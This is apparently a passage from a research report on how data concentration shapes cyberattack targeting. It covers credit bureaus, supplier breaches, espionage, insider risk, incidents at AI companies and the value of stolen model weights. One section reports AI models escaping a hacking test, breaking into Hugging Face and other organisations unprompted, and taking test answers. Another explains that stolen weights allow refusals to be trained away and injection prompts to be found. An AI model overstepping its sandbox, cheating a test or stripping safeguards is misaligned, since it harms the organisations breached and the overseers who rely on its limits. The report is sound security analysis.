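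The three bureaus make a fairly good comparison. All of them had data that a foreign intelligence service would want, and all learned of the Struts flaw in March 2017. Senate investigators found that TransUnion started patching within days, and that Experian found a vulnerable server, took it offline and fixed it. Both kept better inventories of their systems than Equifax and scanned them more often, and neither reported a breach through the flaw. Because the three bureaus were roughly the same size, size can't explain why only Equifax lost its data, and the difference that spring was probably maintenance. For the same reason, the comparison can't show whether a bureau with ten times the data would need ten times the care.

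## How do criminals, states and insiders choose targets?

An identity thief, a contractor's employee and, according to American prosecutors, four Chinese military officers have all taken data from credit bureaus or their partners. They had different uses for the data, so the size of the collection probably mattered to them in different ways.

### Attacking everyone, or one victim at a time

Criminals who want money can attack many people at once or work on each victim individually. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, calls an attack scalable if reaching twice as many people costs much less than twice as much. Phishing is scalable because sending two million emails costs barely more than sending one million. When each victim needs individual work, the cost rises in proportion to the number of victims. For example, a criminal who researches an employee and then phones the company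 in that person's name has to start again for the next company.

Florêncio and Herley (2013), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, use this difference to explain why most internet users come to little harm despite weak passwords and old software. In their model, someone who attacks N people at once expects to earn

(1 − b) × N × (average of p × G) − C

where p is the chance that the attack works on a given person, G is the gain from that person, b is the chance that a bank or other service blocks the fraud, and C is the cost of reaching all N people.

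Florêncio and Herley suppose that 1 percent of bank customers use their dog's name as a password, that a program can find the dog's name online for 1 percent of people, and that it can find the bank username for 1 percent. The attack then opens one account for every million people tried. If that account holds $100 and a hundred criminals run the same attack, each earns about $1 per million people. A customer with such a password is safe because too few others have one to make the attack worthwhile.

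A criminal who has already picked a victim can use any weakness that victim has, so carelessness is much more dangerous. But the criminal has to recover the cost of the attack from a single target. An attack that costs $10,000 and works 5 percent of the time is profitable only if a success brings in more than $200,000. If only one target in ten turns out to have anything the criminal can sell, that figure rises to $2 million.

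Good targets are hard to identify. Herley considers a criminal who needs one attack in 20 to pay off when only one person in 10,000 is worth attacking. That criminal must find a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among the worthwhile targets as among everyone else. Herley's earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, concludes that attacks carried out by hand are worthwhile only when value is both visible and very concentrated.

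A large store of data usually meets both conditions. The owner often advertises how many customers they have, so a criminal can identify a valuable target without searching through many poor ones. This is a good reason to expect attackers who work by hand to go after larger holders more often (claim a) and to spend more on each (claim b). This reasoning doesn't apply to scalable attacks, which reach large and small holders alike.

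Criminals also have to turn stolen data into money. Herley reports that stolen bank logins sold for fractions of a penny per dollar, because banks can reverse transfers and thieves run short of people to pass the money on. A thief who struggles to turn data into money gains little from stealing ten times as much.

Criminals who use ransomware, which typically locks a victim's files until the victim pays, don't need to find a buyer for stolen data. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 breaches from October 2024 to November 2025, and 48 percent of them involved ransomware. How much a victim will pay depends partly on how much the disruption costs. A busy hospital with 50,000 patient records may therefore be a better target than an archive of 50 million records that nobody needs urgently.

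### Do criminals choose by size or by ease of entry?

Ease of entry seems to matter more at the start. In Verizon's breaches, excluding staff errors and misuse, attackers got in through a software flaw in 31 percent of cases, through phishing in about 16 percent and with stolen login details in 13 percent. Verizon also examined 991 flaws from a US government list of those that attackers are known to use. Attackers tried nearly half of them almost every day, and 80 percent of that group dated from before 2024. Attackers who still try such old flaws are presumably looking for anyone who hasn't fixed them.

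Many attacks on small businesses are opportunistic, according to a Verizon passage quoted in the Cyber Readiness Institute's *2026 Verizon Cyber Report*. Verizon attributes them more to stolen passwords and unpatched devices than to the victim's industry or revenue.

Large businesses may be more likely than small ones to be hit by ransomware, even though small and medium-sized businesses made up 96 percent of known victims in Verizon's data, according to Smart Industry's *SMBs, manufacturers are the most vulnerable to cyberattacks, Verizon report finds*. The Cyentia Institute cites an official estimate that 99.9 percent of American businesses are small. If that held everywhere, large businesses would be 0.1 percent of all businesses and 4 percent of victims, so each would be about 40 times as likely to be a victim as a small one. This estimate is very rough, since the two sources may define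 "small" differently and many small businesses have no employees and little to attack.

Opportunistic criminals can still attack large companies more often, because those companies have more machines for a scan to find. Size may also matter once the criminal sees whose network it is. Some criminals break in only to sell access to others, and they often advertise the victim's revenue, which suggests that buyers will pay more for access to a large company.

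Larger organisations are somewhat better at stopping an attack once it has begun. In a survey by the security company Sophos (2026), 34 percent of organisations with 100 to 250 employees stopped ransomware attacks before encryption or extortion, compared with 46 percent of those with 3,001 to 5,000. Between the midpoints of these ranges, staff numbers rise about 23-fold, while the attackers' success rate falls by less than a fifth, from 66 to 54 percent. This gives a vulnerability elasticity of about −0.06. If vulnerability fell equally slowly as the amount of data grew, better defence would do very little to stop the expected loss per record from rising with size (claim c).

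AI may narrow the gap in risk between large and small targets. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) argues that a shortage of skilled attackers has protected many badly defended companies, and that AI will end this protection by making attacks cheaper. If the $10,000 attack in the earlier example cost $100, it would pay whenever success brought in more than $2,000. Small holders would then face attacks that only large ones face now. This would weaken claim (a), but it would also leave everyone worse off.

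So far, the evidence is mostly of criminals using AI for common attack techniques. Verizon and the AI company Anthropic studied 793 people who had misused Anthropic's models for hacking. The median person sought help with about 15 attack techniques, and fewer than 2.5 percent of the techniques observed were rare. But the data end in February 2026, and Verizon warned that the finding might be out of date by publication.

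### One supplier, hundreds of victims

A company can also concentrate access to data that belongs to others. Its software may contain a flaw or a back door that lets attackers into its customers' systems, as happened with SolarWinds in 2020. It may store its customers' data, as Snowflake does. Or it may have a connection to a customer's network, which is how attackers reached the retailer Target in 2013. Verizon counts breaches through any of these routes as third-party breaches and finds that attackers increasingly combine the routes.

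In 2025, attackers stole data from customers of Salesforce, whose software holds companies' sales and support records. Many Salesforce customers also used Drift, a chat tool made by Salesloft. To connect the two, each customer gave Drift a token, a digital key that lets one program read data in another without a password. The attackers stole these tokens, or the means of making them, from Salesloft and used the tokens to download each customer's data from Salesforce.

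Google's security researchers said the August 2025 theft may have affected more than 700 organisations. Several were security companies, including Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks. The attackers also searched the stolen records for passwords and keys to other systems. In a separate set of attacks that year, criminals phoned employees, posed as technical support and persuaded them to connect a malicious program to their company's Salesforce account.

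The 700 organisations had separate accounts, and many presumably had good security, but Salesloft held keys to all of them. Stealing those keys made the attack scalable, because the attackers didn't have to break into each organisation by hand. If breaking into the supplier cost $50,000 and downloading each customer's data cost $100, attacking all 700 would cost $120,000, or about $170 each. Attacking them one by one at $10,000 each would cost $7 million.

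An attacker who breaches a shared supplier gains the combined value of all its customers' data, but the supplier bases its security budget on its own, much smaller business. Claim (c) is therefore more plausible for shared suppliers than for large companies in general.

The 2024 thefts from Snowflake's customers were easier to prevent. Attackers used customers' stolen passwords to log in to accounts that didn't require a second proof of identity, so each customer could have protected itself by requiring one. Verizon later found that 14 percent of organisations had a Snowflake administrator account without that second check, compared with 37 percent on rented cloud infrastructure. Verizon takes the lower Snowflake figure as a sign that most customers had learned from the thefts.

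Third parties were involved in 48 percent of the breaches in Verizon's latest report, up from 30 percent a year earlier. The increase probably overstates how much attackers have turned to shared suppliers. The measure includes most break-ins through a flaw in a supplier's product, even if the victim could have installed a patch months before. The sample also changed from the previous edition, which covered 12,195 breaches, according to ASIS International. Verizon added contributors and gathered more data in bulk from large extortion campaigns, each of which can add hundreds of breaches to the count. Some of the growth is probably real, though, because Cyentia found in different data that attacks through third parties had doubled among large organisations.

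### What does a state want from personal records?

Florêncio and Herley's model leaves out attackers who value data beyond its market price, as most intelligence services do. An intelligence service starts with a question, such as who works for a rival's spy agency, then looks for an organisation that holds the answer and spends according to how much it wants that answer.

The breach record fits this. Espionage was a motive in 71 percent of the utility breaches in Verizon's data and 33 percent of those in public administration, but only 3 percent in finance and 2 percent in healthcare. Banks and hospitals hold plenty of personal data, so states don't seem to go after every large store of it. The shares are low partly because these sectors attract so much ordinary crime, but multiplying each share by the number of breaches still gives only roughly 40 espionage cases in finance and 30 in healthcare,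 compared with 420 at utilities and 800 in public administration.

Virus Bulletin's *Research paper profiles victims of targeted attacks* (2015) describes a study of who receives emails written to deceive a particular person or organisation. Large organisations working in national security and international affairs were at the highest risk. Because the study looked at who was targeted, not only who was fooled, it bears more directly on claim (a) than breach counts do. It suggests that size attracts states, at least among organisations whose work interests them.

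When Attorney General William Barr announced the charges over Equifax, he also blamed China for three other large thefts of personal data. China has denied involvement in such thefts.

| Holder | Made public | Scale | What the records contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Office of Personnel Management | 2015 | About 22 million people | Background checks listing relatives, foreign contacts and debts; 5.6 million people's fingerprints |
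| Anthem, a health insurer | 2015 | Nearly 79 million people | Social Security numbers, addresses and employment details |
| Marriott, a hotel company | 2018 | Up to 383 million guest records | Travel dates and some passport numbers |

Together, these datasets can answer questions that none could answer alone. Suppose an intelligence service wants to recruit someone with access to American secrets. The personnel files name about 20 million people who have had background checks. If credit files show that 2 percent of them are in serious debt, 400,000 remain. If hotel records show that 1 percent of those have visited a city where the service can safely approach them, 4,000 remain. The percentages are invented, but each dataset makes the list easier for people to work through. No public evidence shows that China has combined the files in this way.

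A complete set of records is also more useful to a spy agency, because it can learn from who is missing. American newspapers reported in 2015 that the CIA had withdrawn officers from the embassy in Beijing after the theft of US government personnel files. The files covered State Department employees but not CIA employees, so an embassy employee who didn't appear in them might be a spy.

Identifying intelligence officers by elimination works only if the files are nearly complete. In a hypothetical embassy with 90 diplomats and 10 intelligence officers, a file covering half the diplomats leaves 55 people unaccounted for, of whom 18 percent are officers. A file covering 90 percent of the diplomats leaves 19 people, of whom 53 percent are officers. A complete file leaves only the 10 officers, so the last tenth of the records is worth far more to the thief than the first.

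A dataset's value to a state also depends on what the state has already stolen. A hotel chain has no way of knowing what that is, so it could judge its guest list to be of little interest to anyone and still be a high priority for a foreign intelligence service.

Organisations with determined enemies can still have poor defences. Murphy and Stone cite a study that attributed the attack on the Office of Personnel Management partly to weak management and internal politics, much as investigators did with the attack on Equifax.

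### What can one insider take?

Few breaches involve employees stealing data. Deliberate misuse of access accounted for just under 4 percent of the breaches in Verizon's report, down from a peak of nearly 8 percent in the 2024 edition, and Cyentia also found a long decline. Even in these cases, the most common motive was convenience, such as emailing files home to keep working. About a third had a financial motive, and 4 percent involved espionage.

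Serious insider incidents are rare but can be very damaging. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) points out that insiders need little technical skill because they already have access, and that states or activists may recruit them.

Concentration increases what each insider can take. Suppose ten stores hold a million records each, and each store has ten administrators. If every administrator has a 0.1 percent chance per year of stealing everything they can reach, the expected loss is 100,000 records a year. If the stores merge and all 100 administrators can reach all ten million records, the expected loss rises to a million. If the merged store needs only ten administrators, the expected loss is 100,000 again. Merging therefore doesn't increase the expected loss from insiders if the number of people with full access falls in proportion to the number of stores.

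That calculation assumes that people are no more likely to steal from a larger store. But outsiders can afford to offer larger bribes for more valuable data, and employees' salaries don't usually rise with its value. A state could also use threats, and a recruiter needs only one insider. Verizon reports data from nearly 270,000 work computers suggesting that about one employee in 500 had viewed material, such as extremist content, that could expose them to blackmail. If that rate applied to administrators, a group of 10 would have a 2 percent chance of including at least one such person, and a group of 100 would have an 18 percent chance, though few of these people would ever face blackmail.

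Insiders are also hard to catch, because they use access that their employer gave them. Verizon recommends reviewing the recent activity of anyone with access to sensitive data who resigns or loses their job, and reports that this check has uncovered many breaches.

### What do threat reports leave out?

Most published threat reports come from companies that sell security products or services. They describe detected attacks, mainly on those companies' own customers. Verizon tries to reduce this bias by combining data from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces and insurers, but warns that what it can see still varies by industry and region.

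Ransomware is easy to detect because the attacker demands money, while a spy tries to stay hidden. The intruders in Marriott's reservation system went unnoticed for about four years. State-affiliated groups account for close to 15 percent of the breaches by outsiders in Verizon's data. If their breaches were a quarter as likely to be discovered as those by other outsiders, their true share would be about 41 percent.

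Criminals also lie about whom they have attacked. Verizon compared the victims that ransomware groups announced with payments into the groups' known accounts, and found that in the median group about 9 percent of announced victims had paid, compared with 31 percent of victims in its other data. If the groups' real victims paid at the higher rate, about 70 percent of the announcements would be false. That estimate is probably too high, because groups sometimes don't announce victims who pay quickly. But a group that wants publicity has a reason to invent famous victims, which would make attackers seem more interested in large organisations than they are.

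### When does each attacker respond to a bigger prize?

| Attacker | A larger store matters when | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal running a scalable attack | The attack has already worked and the criminal sees who the victim is | More effort after the break-in |
| Criminal working by hand | Outsiders can see the value, and the criminal can sell the data or ransom it | More attacks, and more effort on each |
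| Criminal going through a supplier | One supplier's keys open many customers' data | More effort against the supplier, even if it is small |
| State | The store covers people or subjects the state cares about, especially if it is nearly complete or matches files the state already has | More effort, with little regard to resale value |
| Insider | One person's access reaches the whole store | Larger bribes or stronger threats from outsiders |

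## What data do AI companies accumulate, and have attackers gone after it?

Most of the databases described so far hold the same few facts about each person, such as a name, an address and a Social Security number. AI companies also store account details like these, but most of what they store is material that users typed or uploaded to get help with it. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If each sent ten messages a week, the company would receive more than 600 billion messages a year.

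### What piles up

| What the company or its supplier holds | Why it holds it | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Users return to them, and the company may check them for abuse or train on them | Blackmail, fraud, reading a business's plans |
| Uploaded files | The model needs them to answer | Sell or ransom contracts, code or medical records |
| Long-term memory | Users don't want to repeat themselves | Get a short profile of someone without reading years of chats |
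| Keys to connected email and company systems | The assistant needs them to act for the user | Open accounts at other organisations |
| Customers' private training data | Customers want a model adapted to their business | Learn how the customer works |
| Records of the people who write and grade training examples | Data-labelling suppliers must hire, pay and check them | Identity theft |

A lawsuit against Mercor, a labelling supplier, gives some idea of the last category. The plaintiffs allege that Mercor collected background checks, monitored contractors' computers and used recorded job interviews to train AI models, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Mercor disputes the claims.

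Stolen conversations used to be worth little to thieves because someone had to read them. Suppose one chat in 10,000 contains something worth $100. A person reading one chat a minute would take about 167 hours to get through 10,000. If a language model can read 1,000 chats for a dollar, the search costs $10. So an archive becomes more valuable to thieves as AI gets cheaper, even if the company adds nothing to it.

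### How long it stays

The amount of data an AI company holds depends on how fast the data arrives and how long the company keeps it. If chats arrive at a steady rate, keeping them for five years instead of 30 days leaves about 60 times as many for an intruder to copy in a single breach. Anthropic made that change in August 2025 for consumers who let it train on their chats. Memory features also lengthen retention, because they work only if the company keeps something from earlier conversations.

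Courts can also make AI companies keep more data. In May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers. OpenAI normally erased such chats within 30 days. The order covered new deletions until late September. If people deleted chats at a steady rate, OpenAI would by then have held more than five times as many deleted chats as usual. The company said it stored them separately and let only a small legal and security team access them, which should make them harder to steal along with its other data. But deleted chats probably include many of users' most private ones.

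### Keys to other organisations' data

An assistant that answers questions about a user's email needs an access token for the mailbox, and a thief who steals the token can usually get in without a second proof of identity. Attackers stole similar tokens from Salesloft in 2025. The AI company may store very little of the email, so a count of the data it holds would leave out most of what a thief could reach.

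In an invented example, an AI company has 1,000 business customers, and a thief could get $1,000 for each one's chats, or $1 million in total. If 200 of those customers have each also connected a mailbox or file store worth $50,000 to the thief, the total rises to $11 million. In Brolley and colleagues' model, the company would need eleven times the resistance to keep the thief's chance of success the same. Yet connecting a mailbox takes the customer a few clicks and may bring the AI company no extra revenue to spend on security.

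The attackers probably targeted Drift, Salesloft's chat tool, because it had access to customers' other accounts, but nobody has established why they picked it over similar tools.

Connections can also leak data without any attacker. In May 2025 Asana, a project management software company, released a connector that let AI assistants read customers' Asana data. BeyondMachines reports that a flaw in the connector could show one organisation's data to another. Asana found the flaw after about a month, by which time roughly 1,000 customers had used the connector.

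Chat logs also contain passwords and access codes that people paste into their prompts. A company that has never offered to connect to anyone's email may therefore still hold thousands of working credentials for other systems, without knowing which ones.

### Databases left open

Some of the largest known exposures did not involve a break-in. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone could open a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including secret keys and users' chats. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz contacted the company. Nobody has said how many people the entries concerned or shown that a thief found them before Wiz did.

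In October 2026 the news site Cybernews found a similar lapse at the AI platform 302.ai. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that 17.6 million files were exposed, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information, and that no one has confirmed malicious access. The files also included business documents, according to Abdullahi's *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (2026).

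These cases are evidence of weak defences but little evidence of what attackers want. Fame also affects which cases get reported. Wiz examined DeepSeek because the company had just become famous, and an equally careless company that few people had heard of might never have made the news.

### Breaches through suppliers

OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics company, to analyse how people used its developer website. In November 2025 an attacker got into Mixpanel by sending its employees fraudulent text messages, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach*. The attacker exported names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers (OpenAI, *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident*, 2025). The exported data did not include chats, passwords or payment details.

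OpenAI did not say how many people were affected. It first described them as users of its developer service, and three weeks later added that they included a limited number of ChatGPT users, some of whom had only asked the help centre a question. OpenAI has published nothing to suggest that the attacker went to Mixpanel for OpenAI's data in particular. The stolen list could still help someone attack OpenAI's customers, because it names people who build software on OpenAI's models and probably hold keys to them. OpenAI warned those affected to expect convincing phishing emails.

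Mercor's breach in March 2026 exposed far more about each person. It began with LiteLLM, a free program that lets other software send requests to many AI models. Attackers slipped malicious code into an update, and Mercor was among the companies that installed it (TechRepublic, *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*, 2026). A machine running LiteLLM usually has keys to several AI services, which may be why the attackers picked LiteLLM.

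Mercor called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected. The Next Web (2026), drawing on court filings and the hackers' own claims, lists about four terabytes of stolen data, of which roughly three were video interviews and identity documents and the rest was mostly source code and a user database. The stolen data may have included the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people. The OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) reports that Mercor faced at least seven class actions by April, and also mentions biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers.

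The first stage of this attack hit so many other companies that it almost certainly wasn't aimed at Mercor. But 40,000 names and Social Security numbers fit in a few megabytes, so whoever copied four terabytes either wanted more than that or took everything within reach. The gang Lapsus$ claimed to have the data, although according to The Record, the LiteLLM attack was reportedly the work of another group, TeamPCP. One group may have gained access to thousands of companies and another chosen which ones to steal from. That would resemble the Equifax breach, where most of the visible effort came after the attackers got in.

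Mercor also held data about how its clients train their models. Meta paused its work with the company after the breach. LLMBase's *Meta Pauses Mercor Partnership After Data Breach Exposes AI Training Secrets* (2026) describes such data as core intellectual property that AI companies normally hide from each other. A supplier that serves several leading AI companies gathers secrets that those companies would not agree to store together.

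### Thieves who wanted access to AI models

Fireworks AI runs open-weight models for other businesses and has more than 10,000 customers. It suffered two breaches in October 2026. In the first, discovered on 6 October, a well-known criminal group took billing information and keys from a "limited number of customer accounts", according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). In the second, attackers broke into a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' development machines and used that access to reach the machines on 24 October. They got datasets, more keys and some incomplete model weights belonging to customers.

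Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* that Fireworks linked the attack to a group that resells stolen access to language models. Running a large model is expensive, so a key that charges the cost to someone else is easy to sell. Cornelißen also cites Wiz's account of a wave of attacks that month on platforms for AI developers. The Fireworks attack is better evidence for claim (a) than anything in the Mixpanel or Mercor cases, because the thieves apparently wanted access to models, which mainly AI companies and their customers have. But nothing public suggests that they came to read people's chats.

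The attackers still got some chats. Notion, whose software businesses use for notes and documents, had sent customers' AI conversations to Fireworks for sorting, for a feature that shows customers how they use AI. Fireworks had kept some of the data despite promising by contract not to. According to *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026), fewer than 1 percent of Notion's workspaces were affected, and for most of those the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them. People who identified themselves in a chat could still be recognized from the text.

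Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) shows that early reports of a breach can be incomplete. On 2 November, Fireworks told Notion about a small stolen dataset, which on inspection held only artificial test data. Notion disconnected from Fireworks on 3 November and deleted everything it had there on 4 November. On 6 November, Fireworks said that customer data might also be involved, and on 8 November it confirmed which data the attackers had reached. Notion advised affected customers to change any password or key they had pasted into a chat.

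An experiment by the security company Dragos suggests that thieves were already looking for such keys. From July to November 2026, its researchers sent AI services about two million prompts containing unique fake secrets, such as passwords and keys to Amazon's cloud. Nobody else had these secrets, so any attempt to use one meant its prompt had leaked. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reports that the test uncovered breaches at three companies that run models for others. None of the three knew until Dragos told them, and the earliest break-in dated from mid-July, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*.

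*測試逾 200 萬個提示詞 資安業者揭 3 家 AI 推理商遭駭洩漏金鑰* (林, 2026) reports that the intruders copied prompts as they arrived and captured an estimated 200 or more working Amazon keys. Within hours, outsiders were using stolen keys to look for files and more secrets, and to try to switch on AI models in the accounts. In this case the intruders were targeting the chats, at least as a place to find keys.

Some resellers that pass prompts between customers and AI companies had also kept copies, even of requests marked for no retention. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenRouter, which routes requests to many providers, dropped three of them after Dragos published its results. OpenRouter also stopped listing 125 of its connections as suitable for customers who want nothing retained. An AI company can therefore accumulate data that its customers,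 and perhaps some of its own managers, believe it deletes.

Planted secrets reveal only thieves who try to use them, so a spy who only reads the prompts stays hidden. The Dragos researchers also point out that planted secrets can't show whether a company sold its logs or an intruder copied them. A Chinese AI lab visited planted web addresses from more than half of the requests, according to 林, and it isn't clear whether the lab obtained them deliberately or picked them up from leaked records.

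### Why Hugging Face?

Hugging Face is a hub where developers share AI models and datasets. In 2024, intruders accessed some of its users' secret keys, according to *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked* (Gülen, 2024). In July 2026, the company announced another intrusion, this time by an autonomous AI agent. What the agent accessed included a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets on the site.

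The agent turned out to be OpenAI's own models. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills with some safeguards off, and the models left the test environment to look for the answers. According to OpenAI (2026), they inferred that Hugging Face might host the answers, then broke in without being told to and took them from its database. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that OpenAI's models also got into other companies, and that Anthropic checked its own records and found that several of its models had broken into three organisations.

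The models targeted Hugging Face for something they inferred it held. Most of the hub's contents were of no use to them and, as far as anyone knows, they were not targeting its users. But the site hosts a large share of the world's shared AI datasets, so it is a sensible first place to look for a particular one. A large collection can attract an attacker who wants a single item and isn't sure where to find it. The economic models leave out this kind of attraction.

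The test answers also had no resale value, yet OpenAI describes its models as "going to extreme lengths" for a narrow goal. A defender who judged the threat by what data sells for on criminal markets would have missed this attack.

*OpenAI Claims Its AI Models Went Rogue and Hacked Another Company* (Palmer, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive had suspected a leading AI company because the agent was so sophisticated. Without OpenAI's admission, though, outsiders could easily have mistaken the break-in for an attempt to steal valuable models, which is a reason to be somewhat skeptical when analysts infer a motive from the target alone.

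### Are AI companies hit more than other software firms?

| Incident | Did an attacker choose it for what it held? | Main reason for thinking so |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Asana and 302.ai | No known attacker | Researchers or the company found the lapse |
| Salesloft Drift | Probably, for its tokens | The attackers used them on hundreds of customers |
| Mixpanel | No sign that they wanted OpenAI's data | OpenAI was one client among many |
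| Mercor | Probably not at first | The same update reached thousands of companies |
| Hugging Face | Yes, for test answers | OpenAI's review of its models' actions |
| Three providers found by Dragos | Probably, for keys in prompts | Outsiders tried stolen keys within hours |
| Fireworks AI | Probably, for access to models | Fireworks' account of the group behind it |

A list like this can't show that AI companies suffer more breaches than similar firms, because it includes only AI companies and their suppliers. A fair comparison would match AI companies with other software firms of similar revenue, age and number of customers, and count incidents the same way for both groups. No such study appears to exist.

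The answer would also depend on which firms count as AI companies. Suppose an ordinary software firm has a 5 percent chance of a serious public breach each year, and four AI companies have one in the same year. If there are 30 AI companies, we would expect 1.5 of them to be breached, and four or more would be breached by chance only about 6 percent of the time. If the definition includes labelling suppliers, resellers and every business that runs models for others, there might be 300 companies. We would then expect 15 to be breached, and four would be far fewer than expected. The table includes Mercor, 302.ai and Fireworks only because it uses the wider definition.

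Publicity probably raises the apparent rate, since a breach involving OpenAI makes the news even when the stolen data is only a list of email addresses. But poor detection lowers it, as with the three companies that learned of their break-ins from Dragos. There is no good way to tell which effect is larger.

*AI Security Priorities* argues that advanced AI systems are becoming more valuable and therefore more likely to face theft and other attacks. This argument is plausible, but it draws on the judgment of more than 20 experts and officials, not a count of attacks, and some of the paper's authors work for a company that sells security testing to AI developers. The same experts ranked better sharing of incident information as the field's second-highest priority. If AI companies pooled their records of failed and successful attacks, researchers could test claim (a) directly.

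The evidence so far doesn't show whether AI companies are attacked more often than their size would explain. It better supports the narrower claim that by late 2026 some criminals were seeking out companies that run AI models for their keys and computing power. These were mostly smaller companies that serve other businesses. Attackers did not reach the main stores of conversations at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which are far larger, in any of the incidents in the table. Those companies may have better defences, or thieves may have found it easier to get what they wanted elsewhere. A more direct test would repeat the Dragos experiment with the same fake secrets planted in ordinary business software, such as customer-support tickets and shared documents, and compare how often someone tries to use them.

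## What are stolen model weights worth to a thief?

In the incidents at AI companies described so far, thieves mostly took keys, chats and contact details. A frontier model's weights are a single working product, unlike a customer database, which contains millions of records that are each worth a little.

| | File of personal records | Weights of a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the file | Worth roughly its share of the whole | Worth little, because the model won't run properly |
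| Number of copies | Other companies often hold the same facts | Only the developer and its hosts have the file, though it may be on many of their machines |
| Resale | Many buyers | Few buyers could use it, and any of them could pass it on |
| Loss of value | Slow, since people keep their birth dates for life | Fast, as newer models appear |
| What else the thief needs | A way to turn the data into money | Chips, the model's architecture and skilled engineers |

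The first row matters if a defender can interrupt the theft. The research organisation RAND (2024) notes that frontier models take up terabytes, so copying one unnoticed could take days. Suppose it takes 50 hours, and each hour the defender has a 2 percent chance of noticing and stopping the copying. The thief then has a 36 percent chance of getting the whole model, and otherwise gets almost nothing of value. Someone copying personal records under the same conditions would keep 62 percent of the file on average.

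A thief also needs to know the model's architecture, meaning its structure before training, but RAND thinks a thief might be able to work it out from the weights. Running the model takes expensive chips. If each chip has 200 gigabytes of memory, a two-terabyte model needs at least ten chips to hold one copy. Many companies and most governments could afford that, but serving millions of customers would take many more chips.

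Stolen weights would be difficult to sell. Hieu Minh Ngo sold Americans' personal data to more than 1,300 criminals, but few criminals have the hardware to run a frontier model, and the first buyer could publish the weights, so that nobody else would need to pay for them. A thief who sold access to the model instead would have to compete with the developer, which has larger data centres. The developer might also recognise its own model, for example if it had trained the model to give an odd reply to a secret phrase.

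### Who would want them?

A rival developer could save the cost of training. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, a RAND author, puts the saving at hundreds of millions of dollars or more. The direct training costs known at the time were lower, at $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but these figures left out much of the spending on staff and infrastructure. The rival wouldn't learn from the weights how to train the next model, though, so it would have to steal again or catch up by itself.

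An intelligence service might want a model for hacking or for sorting through intercepted messages. The service could often buy access to the same model under a false name, but then the developer could see its requests and close the account. With the weights, it can run the model in private for as long as it likes.

Other thieves might want to remove the model's safeguards. Nevo points out that anyone with the weights can train away a model's refusals, and that the developer's monitoring no longer applies. This could appeal to criminals, or to a group that wants help making a weapon. Few such groups could steal a frontier model themselves, but they could use one that somebody else had stolen and published. For this purpose, the weights keep their value after a better model comes out, because the old model can still help someone do "something terrible", which is Nevo's main worry.

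The weights would also help a thief attack the model's users. The thief could privately test millions of prompts and study the model's internal calculations to find wording that makes it ignore its instructions. The same wording would probably work on the public version, and could, for example, make a bank's AI assistant reveal customers' details. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers may already be able to use open-weight models to find flaws in similar closed ones. Such attacks would appeal to criminals and spies, especially as more businesses rely on one model. The thief would have to keep the theft secret, because a developer that knew about it could look for the same flaws and fix them.

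A rival laboratory, or a state that supports one, might use a stolen model to speed up its own AI research. The thief would need a great deal of computing power to run the model and the experiments designed with it.

Finally, an activist who believes that everyone should have the model needs neither chips nor a buyer, and could simply post the file online.

### A rough estimate of the value

A thief gains only what the stolen model offers beyond the best free one, and only until free models catch up. For a rival developer, a simple estimate is

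value = cost of a year's progress × lead in years − running costs

where the lead is how far the stolen model is ahead of the best open-weight model.

The estimate below assumes that developing a leading model costs $500 million, in line with the hundreds of millions that Bengio and colleagues give, and that this buys one year of progress. It also assumes that the thief processes 400 billion tokens a month, the pieces of text that make up about 300 billion words. At RAND's 2024 estimate of half a cent per thousand tokens, running the model costs $2 million a month.

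Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the leading closed models on 3 December. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an average gap of about four months. The gap is wider for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

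| Lead over the best free model | Training cost saved | Running costs | Value to a rival developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (Raschka) | $125 million | $6 million | $119 million |
| 4 months (Mozilla) | $167 million | $8 million | $159 million |
| 6.5 months (Barry, hacking only) | $271 million | $13 million | $258 million |
| 12 months (invented, for an unreleased model) | $500 million | $24 million | $476 million |

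These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, mainly because of the first assumption. If a year's progress costs $5 billion, a three-month lead is worth about $1.2 billion. Running costs hardly matter in either case. The measurements also cover only how long open models took to reach old scores, while the value to a thief depends on how soon open models will match the stolen one. The table assumes that this gap will be the same as in the past.

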